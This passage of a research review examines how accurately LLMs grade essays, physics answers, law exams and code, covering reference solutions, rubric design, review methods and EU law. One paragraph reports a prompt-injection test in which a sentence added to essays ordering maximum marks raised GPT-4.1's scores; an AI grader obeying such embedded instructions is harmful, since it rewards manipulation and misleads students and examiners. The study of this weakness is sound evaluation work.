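The human range was also generous. For each criterion, Karjus and colleagues took the lower and the higher of the two human scores, then added up the lower scores and the higher scores to get the ends of the range. If one person gives an essay 3 for content and 1 for spelling, and the other gives it 1 and 3, both totals are 4, but any total from 2 to 6 counts as within the human range.

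Another of their comparisons was biased against the models. It compared a model's distance from the average of the two human scores with each human's distance from that average, which is smaller because the average includes that person's own score.

The researchers also added a sentence to 100 essays ordering the grader to award the maximum score. GPT-4.1 then gave every essay a higher score, by 6.4 points on average. The prompt had no protection against such instructions.

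Kay, Rutherford and colleagues at Cardiff University came to a far more negative conclusion in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (2026). They had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words on seven criteria. The models got either the rubric alone or the rubric with examples of human marks, sometimes with the marker's comments as well. The models' average overall marks ranged from 3.6 points below the human average of 66.1 to 7.3 points above it, but the model and human marks for a single essay could differ by more than 20 points. Marks were most inflated and most tightly bunched when the models had only the rubric and marked all the essays in one long chat, which is a good reason to start a new chat for each essay.

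In Kay and colleagues' study, the models appear to have hardly reproduced the human ranking of the essays, which is a worse problem than the compression of marks that Kay and colleagues describe as the main one. The slope between AI and human marks was only .038, so an essay with a human mark of 80 would get about one point more from the models than an essay with a 50. On individual criteria, the models' marks had between 28% and 76% of the human spread. If the models had ranked the essays as the human markers did and only compressed the marks, the slope would have been at least .28.

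This may be partly due to errors in the human marks, because only one person marked each essay. The researchers also chose essays with a wide range of human marks. This increased the spread of the human marks, partly by selecting essays whose marks were too high or too low by chance, and made the AI marks look more compressed by comparison.

| | OpRaise | Estonia | Cardiff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
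| Task | Psychology exams and coursework, often over 1,000 words | School essays of about 200 or 400 words | Bioscience essays of about 1,500 words |
| Rubric | None, or short descriptions of the bands | Nine criteria, 0 to 3 points each | Seven criteria, each out of 100 |
| Reference | One moderated mark | Average of two people | One person's mark |
| Typical error | 5.2 to 8.3 of 100 | 2.7 to 5.0 of 27 | Up to 24 of 100 for one essay |

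The Estonian models were not obviously better graders. Their smallest average error was 10% of the scale, compared with 5 to 8% for OpRaise, although the percentages aren't strictly comparable because UK markers use only part of their 100 points. The more favourable verdict depends heavily on the measure. Karjus and colleagues asked whether the models' errors were about as large as human disagreement, while Kay and colleagues asked whether the models separated strong essays from weak ones. A grader that keeps its scores near the average can have small errors and still separate the essays poorly.

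The task and rubric probably also helped in Estonia, where the essays were short and some criteria amounted to counting spelling or punctuation mistakes. But Karjus and colleagues got similar or better results from conventional language software trained on the human scores. At Cardiff, the levels of the rubric sometimes differed by a single word, such as "excellent" or "outstanding". Kay and colleagues suspect that experienced markers have a feeling for such words that a model lacks, but they didn't test a clearer rubric. Asking the model which of two essays is better would avoid these labels.

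All these results are limited by how consistent the human marks are. The Estonian marks were averages, which should have been easier to match than one person's mark. Human markers agreed least on the short physics essays studied by Yeadon and colleagues, where their rankings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of .05. Giving the models example essays brought their marks closer to the human average but did not improve their ranking of the essays, and the human marks were too inconsistent to provide much of a ranking to learn.

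## Correct answers that do not match the rubric

Graders of calculations, code and law exams usually compare each answer with a reference solution, so a correct answer can lose marks if it looks different. The table gives five common reasons. The first four examples answer the earlier question about the disease test, whose reference answer is 90/981, or 9.2%.

| Why the answer looks different | Example |
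| --- | --- |
| Equivalent wording or notation | The student writes "10 in 109", which is exactly 90/981 |
| Rounding or estimation | The student writes "about 9%" |
| Another method | The student starts from odds of 1 to 99 and multiplies by 10 |
| Sound reasoning after an earlier mistake | The student takes 9% of all 10,000 people instead of 9,900, then works correctly to 9.1% |
| Another defensible conclusion | A law student argues well that the facts do not amount to a contract, but the reference solution finds one |

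An answer that uses different notation, sensible rounding or another valid method should get full marks. A student should lose marks for an early mistake only once. An answer that reaches a different legal conclusion is the hardest to grade, because the conclusion can change which questions the student still has to answer.

A rule that helps with one kind of answer can cause errors with another. A grader that accepts any number within a quarter of a percentage point of 9.2% will rightly accept "about 9%". It will also accept 9.1% from a student who made a mistake, so it has to check the working too.

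### What a reference solution changes

Yeadon and colleagues, at Durham University, tested how a reference solution affects grading. They used 1,151 physics questions, 720 from the UK's GCSE and A-level school exams and 431 from university textbooks. Most were worth one or two marks. GPT-3.5 had written all the answers for an earlier study. Three people who could see the reference solutions graded the answers, and the majority verdict became the standard. They gave full marks to 652 answers.

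Five models then graded every answer under three conditions: with no solution, with the correct solution and with a false one. The table shows the average error as a share of the marks available.

| Model | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.1% | 8.3% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.0% | 6.5% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.2% | 7.0% | 21.6% |
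| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.5% | 11.2% | 36.9% |
| Grok 4.1 | 11.2% | 10.1% | 38.4% |
| Average of the five marks | 12.7% | 8.3% | 31.6% |

Giving the models the correct solution helped every one of them, but it did not reduce every kind of error. Without the solution, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that human graders had given zero, and with it that number fell to 2. But the number of answers that got zero from all five models and full marks from the human graders rose from 9 to 12.

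The wrong answers that passed when the grader had no solution mostly looked plausible. One question asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. GPT-3.5 gave about 4.2 million newtons, which is the weight of the water, and left out the much larger force from the air above it. The correct total is 28 million newtons. A grader that also leaves out the air will accept the answer, but a grader that has the correct number can tell that the answer is wrong.

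Models sometimes reject correct answers that differ from the reference solution. One question asked how much longer a 100-metre soccer field is than a 100-yard football field. The textbook answer is 9.4 yards, and all five models gave zero to the more precise 9.361. Another question asked roughly how many books fit in a library, with a reference answer of 600,000. The models also rejected sound explanations in unfamiliar wording. To grade such answers correctly, a model has to recognise that two different answers are both acceptable. A reference solution shows only one of them and may even encourage the model to reject the other.

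The rise from 9 to 12 could be chance. But the average errors suggest that having the solution did not help the models grade correct answers. On the 652 answers with full human marks, where the only possible error is a mark that is too low, the models' average mark was off by 7.9% without the solution and 8.4% with it. The published figures imply that the error on the other 499 answers fell from about 19% to 8%, so the whole improvement came from answers that did not deserve full marks.

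The prompt changed along with the solution. The models now had instructions to be strict about what earns credit, which may explain some of the rejections. They also had instructions to credit a clearly correct alternative method, but this doesn't cover rounding, estimates or wording. A rubric can cover these cases explicitly, for example by accepting 9.3 to 9.5 yards, or any well-argued estimate within a factor of three of 600,000 books.

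Real students' answers may be harder or easier to grade than GPT-3.5's. The counts also leave out any correct answer that both the human graders and the models rejected, and the human graders used the same reference answers as the models.

### When the reference solution is wrong

Yeadon and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 make the false solutions by altering the correct ones, for instance doubling the main number, flipping its sign or multiplying it by ten. Every model graded much worse with these than with no solution. On the 652 fully correct answers, the models' average errors rose to between 29% and 60% of the marks. On five questions worth several marks each, all five models gave zero to an answer that people had given full marks.

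The models deferred to the false solution, but not completely. Their average marks still had a rank correlation of .77 with the human marks, compared with .85 without a solution and .89 with the correct one. They often gave a correct answer too few marks but still more than they gave a wrong one, whereas if they had only checked for a match with the false solution, both would have scored about equally badly. A class ranking might therefore look reasonable even if many students failed unfairly.

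The models deferred to the solution partly because the prompt told them to mark by comparing each answer with it. They graded much better without a solution, which suggests that they could often have noticed the error in it. An examiner can test for this problem by grading a few strong scripts both with and without the reference solution. If those scripts lose many marks when the solution is added, the solution needs checking first.

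### Defensible answers in German law

Two different answers to a legal question can be equally good. In Germany, an examiner may not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues it consistently and with weighty reasons. State exams fall under the constitutional freedom of occupation because they control access to a profession. Nagl traces the rule to two 1991 decisions of the Federal Constitutional Court, one of them about multiple-choice exams.

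Under this rule, a candidate does not lose points for reaching a defensible conclusion that differs from the rubric's, but one who supports it with thin arguments can still get fewer points than one who argues it well.

Nagl uses a two-step case to show why this is hard to build into a rubric. Suppose step A, worth 4 points, is whether a buyer and a seller made a contract, and step B, worth 6 points, is whether the seller broke it. The facts support either answer to A. The reference solution finds a contract and continues to B, but one candidate argues convincingly that there was no contract. Without a contract, there is nothing to break, so this candidate rightly stops after A.

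If the grader keeps the total at 10, the candidate gets 4 out of 10. With a pass mark of half the points, the candidate fails without having made a mistake.

If the grader instead removes B and rescales the total to 4, the candidate gets 100%. Someone who found a contract, answered A perfectly and earned 5 of the 6 points on B gets 90%, despite having shown much more. Rescaling also makes A riskier, because losing one point on it lowers the candidate's grade by 25 percentage points, compared with 10 for everyone else.

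Nagl recommends giving the alternative its own path through the rubric, with equal points for equal performance, not equal length. For the candidate who finds no contract, the examiner might give more points for dealing with the best arguments on the other side. The examiner has to decide this because no formula can measure the legal skill each path demands. Alternatively, the exam can ask all candidates for an auxiliary opinion, in which they assume the contract exists and continue to B, so that everyone can earn the same 10 points.

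The grader also needs to record why B is missing. If the facts clearly show a contract, the candidate was wrong to deny it, and skipping B is a carried-forward error, which the examiner may not penalise again. The examiner still decides how heavily to weigh the wrong decision. A new mistake within B still counts separately. If a candidate denies the contract and later relies on it, the grader may not simply pick whichever version scores better.

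Nagl found no study that had tested an automatic grader of legal answers on defensible alternatives or follow-on errors. So even if such a grader agrees well with human graders on ordinary scripts, we don't know whether it would follow the rule.

### Rejected answers and disputes between graders

The German law benchmark *BenGER* provides some evidence that alternative lines of reasoning are a problem. Its grader, GPT-5.4-mini, compared each answer with a single reference solution. The researchers report that the grader disagreed with human reviewers mainly over presentation and over conclusions reached by different reasoning from the reference. They do not report how many disagreements involved different reasoning, so the size of the problem is unknown.

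Across the 45 answers, the grader's average score was within 0.01 points of the reviewers' on a 100-point scale, but its score on a single answer was typically off by 10.8 points. Comparing only the averages would not have revealed the problem.

A Thai study is not evidence of the same problem, though it may seem to be. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained bar examiners and 26 LLMs grade the same 15 answers to questions in the style of the Thai bar exam. All the graders had the official grading regulation and a reference answer.

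The examiners disagreed on three answers to a question about when a director's actions bind a company. The candidates reached the right conclusion but did not cite the exception for people who deal with the company in good faith, which decides the case. One examiner gave these answers 1, 1 and 2 points out of ten, and the other two gave them between 6 and 8. The regulation allows 0 to 1 points for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning, but it does not specify which applies when the decisive citation is missing.

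Of the 26 models, 22 scored these answers in or near the majority's range. None consistently matched the stricter examiner, though GPT-5.4 Nano came closest, with an average of 2.3. The researchers checked nine explanations from three leading models, and all nine mentioned the missing citation, so the difference from the strict examiner was in how many points to deduct for it.

The examiners in this dispute need to decide how many points to deduct for the missing citation. Adding another approach to the rubric would not help, because no candidate used an unforeseen one. When a grader does reject a valid alternative, the rubric needs a way to give it credit.

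The Thai result also shows a risk in choosing an LLM by how closely it agrees with a panel. If two examiners disagree with the third, the choice will favour models that share the majority view. Akarajaradwong and colleagues treat the strict view as legitimate, but only one examiner held it, so the study can't show how common it is. The strict examiner gave the other 12 answers an average of 5.5 points, and the other two examiners gave them 6.1 and 6.3, so general harshness explains little of the split.

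### Using two rubrics and keeping the higher score

A simple way to protect unusual answers is to grade them twice. At the University of California, Irvine, Yu and colleagues gave most calculus problems a fixed rubric, which awards points for particular steps, and a flexible one, which awards points for coherent reasoning and allows other methods and equivalent forms. The model grades each answer with the two rubrics in separate calls, and the student gets the higher score.

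One student summed the infinite series discussed earlier but left the result as

(2²/3⁶) / (1 − 2/3),

which equals the expected 4/243. The solution also contained a confusing extra line. With the fixed rubric, the model took off half a point for the unclear first term and another half for the summation, giving 2 out of 3. With the flexible rubric it gave full marks, as the teaching assistant had done.

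The researchers compared the methods on four quizzes with harder problems. On all four, taking the higher score gave a smaller average error, measured against the teaching assistants' grades, than using either rubric alone. The researchers did not systematically compare this method with other ways of combining the scores, such as averaging.

Taking the higher score also passes on whichever error is more generous. Suppose both rubrics are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation s. The higher score is the average of the two plus half the gap between them. The average size of the gap is 2s/√π, so the higher score is inflated by

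s/√π ≈ 0.56s.

If s is half a point, the average student gains 0.28 points. The same model reads the same transcription both times, so the errors are probably correlated, which reduces the inflation. At a correlation of .5, the average gain would be 0.40s, or 0.20 points. A perfect answer can't score above full marks, so the inflation benefits students with incomplete or incorrect answers.

If errors in both directions were equally common and equally large, keeping the higher score would not reduce the mean absolute error. On average, the higher score would be too high by as much as the lower one was too low, so keeping it would be no more accurate than picking one of the two at random. The smaller error at Irvine therefore suggests that the model's scores tended to be too low, at least compared with the teaching assistants'. Even the system's reported scores for these quizzes were 0.05 to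 0.59 points lower than theirs on average. Adding a small bonus to every score might also have reduced the error, without treating unusual methods differently.

The flexible rubric is sometimes the stricter one. Yu and colleagues found that it could give a lower score when individual steps looked right but contradicted each other. Using the higher score then ignores the contradiction and keeps the points for the separate steps. In practice quizzes, where false passes do the most harm, it would be safer to recheck any answer whose two scores differ widely.

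### Automatic tests that reject working programs

Grading a program by running it keeps the look of the code from affecting the result, but the tests can still reject a correct program, because the person who writes them may build in details of one particular solution. Companies that develop AI models had this problem with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that they used to compare their models. Each task came from a real problem report in an open-source Python project. A model succeeded if its fix passed hidden tests, which were based on the original developer's fix.

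OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One task asked for an improvement to a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared in the original fix but not in the task description. A model that made the tool work perfectly would still fail if it had chosen another name. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. In one case, the original fix had solved three problems, but the description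 covered only one.

OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but it still amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. Three expert reviewers had already screened each task for these flaws in 2024. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests for its models' failures, but the missing function name is easy to check.

The flawed tests could also reward memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions alone. On one of them, the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered a required setting from the software's release history. A student who had seen the answer key would have the same advantage over one who solved the problem independently.

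OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests again rejected working solutions, but others checked too little and let incomplete fixes pass. Engineers judged weak tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while a review by AI agents with a final human check found this in only 4.1%. The earlier audit was less likely to find weak tests because it had selected tasks that the model often failed.

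A programming teacher can avoid some of these faults by specifying every function name and output format that the tests rely on. The tests should otherwise check what the program does, not how it is built. The teacher can also catch faults by running the tests on several correct programs by different people, and on a few deliberately incomplete ones, before any student submits work.

### Sending unforeseen answers to a person

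No examiner can list every correct answer in advance. A rubric can become too narrow without anyone noticing, so Tkachenko and colleagues tell the LLM that improves their rubrics not to add criteria overly specific to one approach. Nagl recommends that the LLM grader send the examiner any answer that takes an unforeseen approach, however confident the grader is in its mark.

These answers are hard to notice. In the Durham experiment, all five models wrongly gave zero to the 12 correct answers, so grading with a second or third model would not have flagged any of them. The rubric should therefore include a separate label for "uses another method", although this will catch only the answers that the model identifies as different.

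For calculations, a program can independently check the final answer by comparing its value with the reference. Yu and colleagues plan to have a person review answers that clearly support the correct result but do not get full marks. If the fixed rubric's 2 out of 3 had been the final score, this check would have flagged the answer from the student who left the series unsimplified. Some students whose answers are flagged will have reached the right number by faulty reasoning, so the reviewer should read the working before restoring any points.

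Legal arguments and explanations have no final number to check. Nagl suggests that a rubric could reserve up to a tenth of the points for things such as a sound solution that nobody foresaw, if the examiner gives a written reason. Those points could make up for one unusual argument, but not for the six out of ten lost by the candidate who found no contract. The rubric needs a new path for that script.

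## Checking an LLM grader and deciding what a person reviews

Even if a person grades the unusual answers, the examiner still has to know whether the LLM grader's other scores are good enough to use. Published results can't establish this for a new exam, because the effect of a strict instruction differed between KAUST's two exams and the accuracy of the OpRaise models differed between universities. Examiners therefore need to test the grader on answers from students in their own course.

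### Testing the grader on local scripts

A test for one course can follow these steps:

1. Draw scripts at random and have two people grade them independently, without seeing each other's scores or the model's.
2. Decide how much error is tolerable, with separate limits for wrong passes and wrong fails.
3. Use part of the sample to choose a model version and a prompt, then fix both, along with the rubric.
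4. Have the model grade the rest of the sample, and compare its errors with the differences between the two people, by question and by score range.
5. If the model stays within the limits, let it grade the remaining scripts.
6. Have people grade a fresh random sample of those scripts, and repeat the test whenever the model, the rubric or the exam changes.

The error limits are set early because almost any error rate can look acceptable once the work of setting up the grader is done. The two people's scores help to set a realistic limit. If they disagree about who passes on 6% of scripts, even a third person would probably not meet a 2% limit. The two people have to settle those disagreements before anyone can count the model's wrong decisions, but their original scores should be kept as the human baseline.

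Comparing errors by question can reveal a faulty rubric. *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (Korthals, Akrong and colleagues, 2025) describes one for a question in an Amsterdam programming course. The rubric took off the full point if the student didn't "explicitly" mention division by zero. GPT-4o often penalised students who wrote some version of "you cannot divide by 0", and it graded 45% of the answers to this question wrongly. After the researchers changed the rubric to accept any mention or explanation, the error rate was 14%, though this figure comes from other models.

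An examiner can check whether the model pulls scores towards the middle by comparing its errors across score ranges. For this to work, two people must score the same scripts, so that the examiner can group the scripts by one person's scores and measure the model's errors against the other's.

The model version matters because a provider can change a model without changing its name. Nagl cites a study in which updates shifted a grader's severity by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Nagl also recommends testing the grader on answers with known outcomes before real grading begins. An empty answer, an off-topic answer and a copy of the question should score near zero, and the reference solution should score high. The examiner can then alter a real answer. Padding it should not raise the score, rephrasing it should not change the score, and deleting the decisive reason should lower it. Examiners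 also need to screen answers before grading for text that could influence the grader.

*Evaluating the Reliability and Agreement of Rubric-Guided LLM Scoring Versus Human Grading* (2026) is an example of a local test. Two instructors and ChatGPT scored 930 answers from three university courses, with a maximum of 15 points per answer. The intraclass correlation (ICC) between the two instructors' total scores was .82, while ChatGPT's was .70 with one instructor and .77 with the other. On each of the five criteria, ChatGPT agreed better with the instructors' average than the instructors did with each other, but this comparison with an average is unfair, and it also made models look better than they were in other studies.

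The researchers then fitted a simple correction for each course on 70% of the answers and tested it on the other 30%. The average error fell from 1.62 to 1.22 points, but the ICC hardly changed (.77 to .78). ChatGPT's scores were already about right on average, so the correction probably reduced the error by pulling them towards the middle. Agreement was still imperfect near the grade boundaries, where a point matters most.

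### How many scripts are enough

Suppose the model makes 8 wrong pass-or-fail decisions in 100 scripts. The observed error rate is 8%, but another 100 scripts might have given 5 or 12. A standard formula (Wilson's) gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the sample. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of scripts and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the range is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

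If 8 of the grader's decisions are wrong in a sample of 100 scripts, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate is roughly 4% to 15%. In a course with 600 students a year, that is between about 25 and 90 wrong decisions. If the examiner had set a limit of 5%, the sample would not show whether the grader meets it. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many scripts, so 32 wrong decisions in 400 would give an interval of roughly 6% to 11%.

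A check that finds no mistakes also leaves some doubt. A grader that is wrong on 3% of scripts has about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in a sample of 100.

The rate of false passes is more uncertain, because only students who should fail can be wrongly passed. Suppose 20 of the 100 students should have failed and the model passed 6 of them, while it failed 2 of the other 80. It missed 30% of the students who should have failed, with a range of 15% to 52%. Drawing extra scripts from around the pass mark and below makes this estimate more precise, but the overall error rate then has to weight each group by its share of the class, or the extra scripts will distort it.

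A hundred scripts with ten questions each contain 1,000 scores, but one faulty rubric may cause the same mistake in dozens of them, so they contain less information than 1,000 independent scores would.

### Grading each answer 20 times

A course can also have people review only the scores most likely to be wrong. Korthals and colleagues do this with a method called SURE (Selective Uncertainty-based Re-Evaluation). The model grades each answer 20 times, and a program keeps the most frequent score. The share of gradings that gave this score is the model's certainty. If it is below 70%, a person grades the answer again. For example, if 13 of the 20 gradings give an answer 0.75 points, the certainty is 65% and a person regrades it. If 16 of them do, the certainty is 80% and the answer keeps its 0.75 points.

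The researchers tested SURE on answers from 46 students to 130 programming exercises and open questions in five assignments. Each question was worth one point, awarded in steps of 0.25. Three or four people graded every answer, and their most frequent score counted as correct. The researchers used the first assignment to choose the 70% threshold and the other four to test it.

The table gives results for three small OpenAI models and for a combination that pools their gradings. A grade counts as within the human range if it lies between the lowest and highest grades based on the human scores. The ranges cover the four test assignments.

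| | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano | gpt-oss-20b | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grades within the human range, no review | 2–15% | 13–48% | 33–76% | 26–56% |
| Grades within the human range, with review | 20–72% | 50–74% | 52–80% | 85–91% |
| Answers scored correctly, with review | 78% | 87% | 89% | 93% |
| Human grading time saved | 42–59% | 40–80% | 78–87% | 26–58% |

Only the combined models matched the human graders, who graded between 91% and 95% of answers correctly. Without review, the combined models put one student 3.2 points below the human range on the Dutch ten-point scale, but with review no student was more than 0.4 points outside it.

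These results overstate SURE's benefits, because nobody regraded the flagged answers. The researchers replaced each flagged score with one that a randomly chosen human grader had already given, and the same graders' scores defined both the correct score and the acceptable range. Flagging more answers therefore automatically brought a model's grades closer to the human ones. The combined models flagged the most work, which partly explains why they did best. The time savings also don't count the time needed to set up and run the models.

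### Consistent mistakes raise no flag

Repeated gradings only show how consistent a model is. If the rubric for the disease question leaves out the odds method, a model may take two points off a perfect answer in all 20 gradings. Its certainty is then 100%, so no one reviews the answer. Korthals and colleagues found that wrong scores often had near-unanimous agreement.

Better models may make consistent mistakes harder to detect. In a further test, GPT-5 graded each answer seven times and was so consistent that SURE saved 93% of the human grading time. The share of its course grades within the human range was 78% without review and 87% with it. Pooling its gradings with those of two weaker models raised the share after review to 96%, but cut the time saved to about 40%. The weaker models' disagreement exposed some of GPT-5's consistent mistakes, but also meant that people had to review many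 more answers.

Pooling works only if the models make different mistakes, so it would not have helped with the correct answers that all five models rejected in the Durham physics study. Korthals and colleagues also tried to get differing scores from a single model by shuffling the rubric's criteria, giving the model strict and lenient roles, and translating the prompts. None of these made the scores more accurate, and translation made them less accurate.

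People need to check some of the answers that the model doesn't flag for review, as well as those it does. Suppose a model scores 1,000 answers, gets 100 wrong and flags 200, including 60 of the wrong ones. Reviewers who check only the flagged answers would miss the other 40 errors, which make up 5% of the 800 unflagged answers. A random check of 100 unflagged answers would find about five of them.

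Choosing the threshold also means deciding how much each kind of error matters. Korthals and colleagues chose theirs with a measure that gives equal weight to a missed error and an unnecessary review. That may suit homework, but in an exam for credit a missed error is usually worse than an unnecessary review. Korthals and colleagues suggest that a cautious examiner could review every answer on which even one grading differs.

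Other warning signs don't depend on the model's certainty. Nagl recommends reviewing answers that contradict themselves, criteria the model could not apply, and scores near the pass mark. If the model quotes the passage that earned each credit, a program can check that the passage is in the answer, but a person still has to judge whether it deserves the credit. Reviewers should form their own view before they see the model's score.

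This can leave people with most of the work. Nagl cites a calculus exam in which people had to grade about 70% of the items before accuracy reached the human level.

### Separate steps or a single request

Some researchers have tried to make the grader itself more accurate by splitting its work into steps. *AutoSCORE*, by Wang, Ding and colleagues, uses one model call to look for the evidence the rubric requires and a second to decide the score from that evidence, the rubric and the original answer.

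One example is a school science question that asks which plastic stretches most and how to improve the experiment. A valid conclusion earns 3 points with two improvements and 2 points with one. A student concluded that plastic B stretched most and suggested stating the type of plastic and the weight on each clamp. The first call recorded the conclusion and the suggestion about weight, but not the one about the type of plastic, and the second call gave 2 points. A teacher can see from this record why the student didn't get full marks, whether or not the omitted suggestion deserved credit.

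Wang and colleagues tested the method on 6,656 answers from US schools. The table shows agreement with the human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), first for one call and then for two.

| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science | .70 → .72 | .53 → .50 | .15 → .26 |
| Biology | .68 → .74 | .70 → .66 | .09 → .06 |
| English | .54 → .63 | .42 → .49 | .35 → .45 |
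| Essays | .25 → .34 | .43 → .58 | .14 → .19 |

Agreement rose in nine of the twelve comparisons, including all six for English and essays, which had the more complex rubrics. The biology rubric only required counting key elements, so a separate step could help little. Mistakes in the first step can also carry over into the score. On the science question, the model's count of improvements to the experiment's design matched a human count in only 72% of the answers checked.

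In the single call, the models had to give a score straight away, so the improvement may come from writing down the evidence first, which a model could also do within one call. All three models are old, and none was built to reason before answering.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, came to the opposite conclusion about extra steps. It compared five grading methods on four sets of expert-graded answers, using five models. Giving the model a single rubric reduced the error most, by 9 to 25 percentage points. Splitting the task into separate criteria did consistently worse. Having a model write the grading prompt, or a program optimise it, often added noise or fitted the prompt too closely to artificial test data.

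However, the RAND study graded answers written by AI models, whose mistakes may differ from students'. It also found that the extra structure of a list of items might help with small models or with tasks that have many criteria. This is compatible with the *AutoSCORE* results, where the smallest model made large relative gains on three of the four tasks. For a teacher using a current model, one call with a good rubric is the sensible starting point. A second step is worth adding only if it reduces errors on the local sample.

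### What the law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems that evaluate learning outcomes to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then must meet these duties only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

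According to Nagl, companies that provide these systems will have to document how accurate the systems are, make them robust against manipulation and keep logs. Universities that use such a system will have to tell students about it and give competent staff the authority to overrule it. Students will be able to demand an explanation of the system's role in a decision.

Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the EU AI Act's high-risk class, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The act has an exception that may cover systems that only do preparatory work for a human evaluation, but Nagl thinks it is unlikely to cover a system that proposes a grade.

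EU data-protection law already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions if the person explicitly consents, if the decision is necessary for a contract, or if a law authorises it with safeguards. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a score can itself be a solely automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. Nagl concludes that an examiner who simply adopts a model's grade risks breaking this rule, though it isn't settled how much review is enough.

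This matters for SURE because nobody reads the answers it doesn't flag. Korthals and colleagues argue that their method meets the AI Act's requirement for human oversight. But Nagl notes that in Germany the examiner must personally read every script in a graded exam. A German examiner could use the flags to decide which answers need a closer look, but not to skip the rest.

In England, Ofqual does not accept AI as the sole marker for the qualifications it regulates, such as GCSEs and A-levels. It does not regulate university degrees.

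## Students scoring their own answers against a rubric

Students revising alone usually have nobody to check their marking. After answering a practice question, they compare their own answer with a model answer or rubric and decide how much credit to give themselves. This step is much the same whether a teacher or an LLM wrote the rubric. Judging their own answer is difficult because they remember what they meant to say and want to be right.

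### How a vague answer passes

The earlier question about the disease test was worth six points, and three were needed to pass. It asked how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease, and why the figure is so far from 90%. A hypothetical student writes, "It's a lot lower than 90% because of the false positives. Maybe 20%." The student then reads the solution, in which 90 of the 981 people who test positive are ill, and scores the answer against the rubric.

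| Criterion | The student's reasoning | Points taken | Points earned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. Finds the 90 ill people who test positive | "That's just 90% of 100. I'd have got that." | 1 | 0 |
| B. Finds the 891 healthy people who test positive | "Same again, it's easy once you start." | 1 | 0 |
| C. Divides the true positives by all the positives | "Yes, we did this in class." | 2 | 0 |
| D. Reaches the number that follows from the student's own figures | "No, 20% was a guess." | 0 | 0 |
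| E. Explains that most positive results come from the much larger healthy group | "I said it was the false positives." | 1 | 0 |

The student gives themselves five points and passes. A generous examiner might accept the explanation for E, but the answer would still earn only one point out of six.

For E, the student has read a missing step into the answer. The answer never mentions how many healthy people there are, but the student has just read about them and now takes "false positives" to include that idea. For C, the student has mistaken recognition for recall. The division looks familiar on the page, but the student will have to produce it from memory in the exam. For A and B, hindsight makes the steps in the solution look so obvious that the student feels sure of having known them all along.

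The amount a student has written can also be misleading. In *Exploring the use of metacognitive monitoring cues following a diagram completion intervention*, students filled in a diagram of the causes and effects described in a text, then predicted their test scores. One student, who filled in all four boxes but got three wrong, predicted 95% and scored 25%.

### The knowledge needed to judge an answer

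The student with the vague answer can't easily see that false positives alone don't explain the low figure. If half of 10,000 people had the disease, the same test would find 4,500 of the ill people and give 450 healthy people a false positive, so 91% of those testing positive would be ill. The original figure is low only because healthy people greatly outnumber ill people. A student who understood this would probably have included it in the answer.

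The rubric states the missing idea, but the student still has to decide whether "because of the false positives" expresses it, which takes much of the understanding the question was testing.

Some answers are easier to check than to produce. A student who struggled to solve an equation can substitute the result back into it, and a programmer can run the code. Self-scoring should be more accurate on tasks like these, because the check depends less on the student's judgement.

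### The Kruger–Dunning dispute

The best-known evidence that weak performers misjudge themselves is *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), in which Justin Kruger and David Dunning asked students to estimate how their test scores compared with other people's. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bottom quarter placed themselves at the 62nd percentile, about 50 points too high. Kruger and Dunning argued that these students lacked the skills they needed to notice their mistakes.

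However, regression to the mean can produce much of this pattern. By definition, the bottom quarter of a class has an average percentile of about 12 and the top quarter one of about 88. If everyone simply guessed their percentile and the guesses averaged 62, the bottom quarter would overestimate by 50 points on average and the top quarter would underestimate by 26, even though the weak students were no worse at judging themselves than the strong ones. Real estimates rise somewhat with performance, but unless they track it closely, most of the pattern remains.

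Luck adds to the effect because some good students score in the bottom quarter on a bad day. Students who score near zero also have little room to underestimate their scores and much more room to overestimate them.

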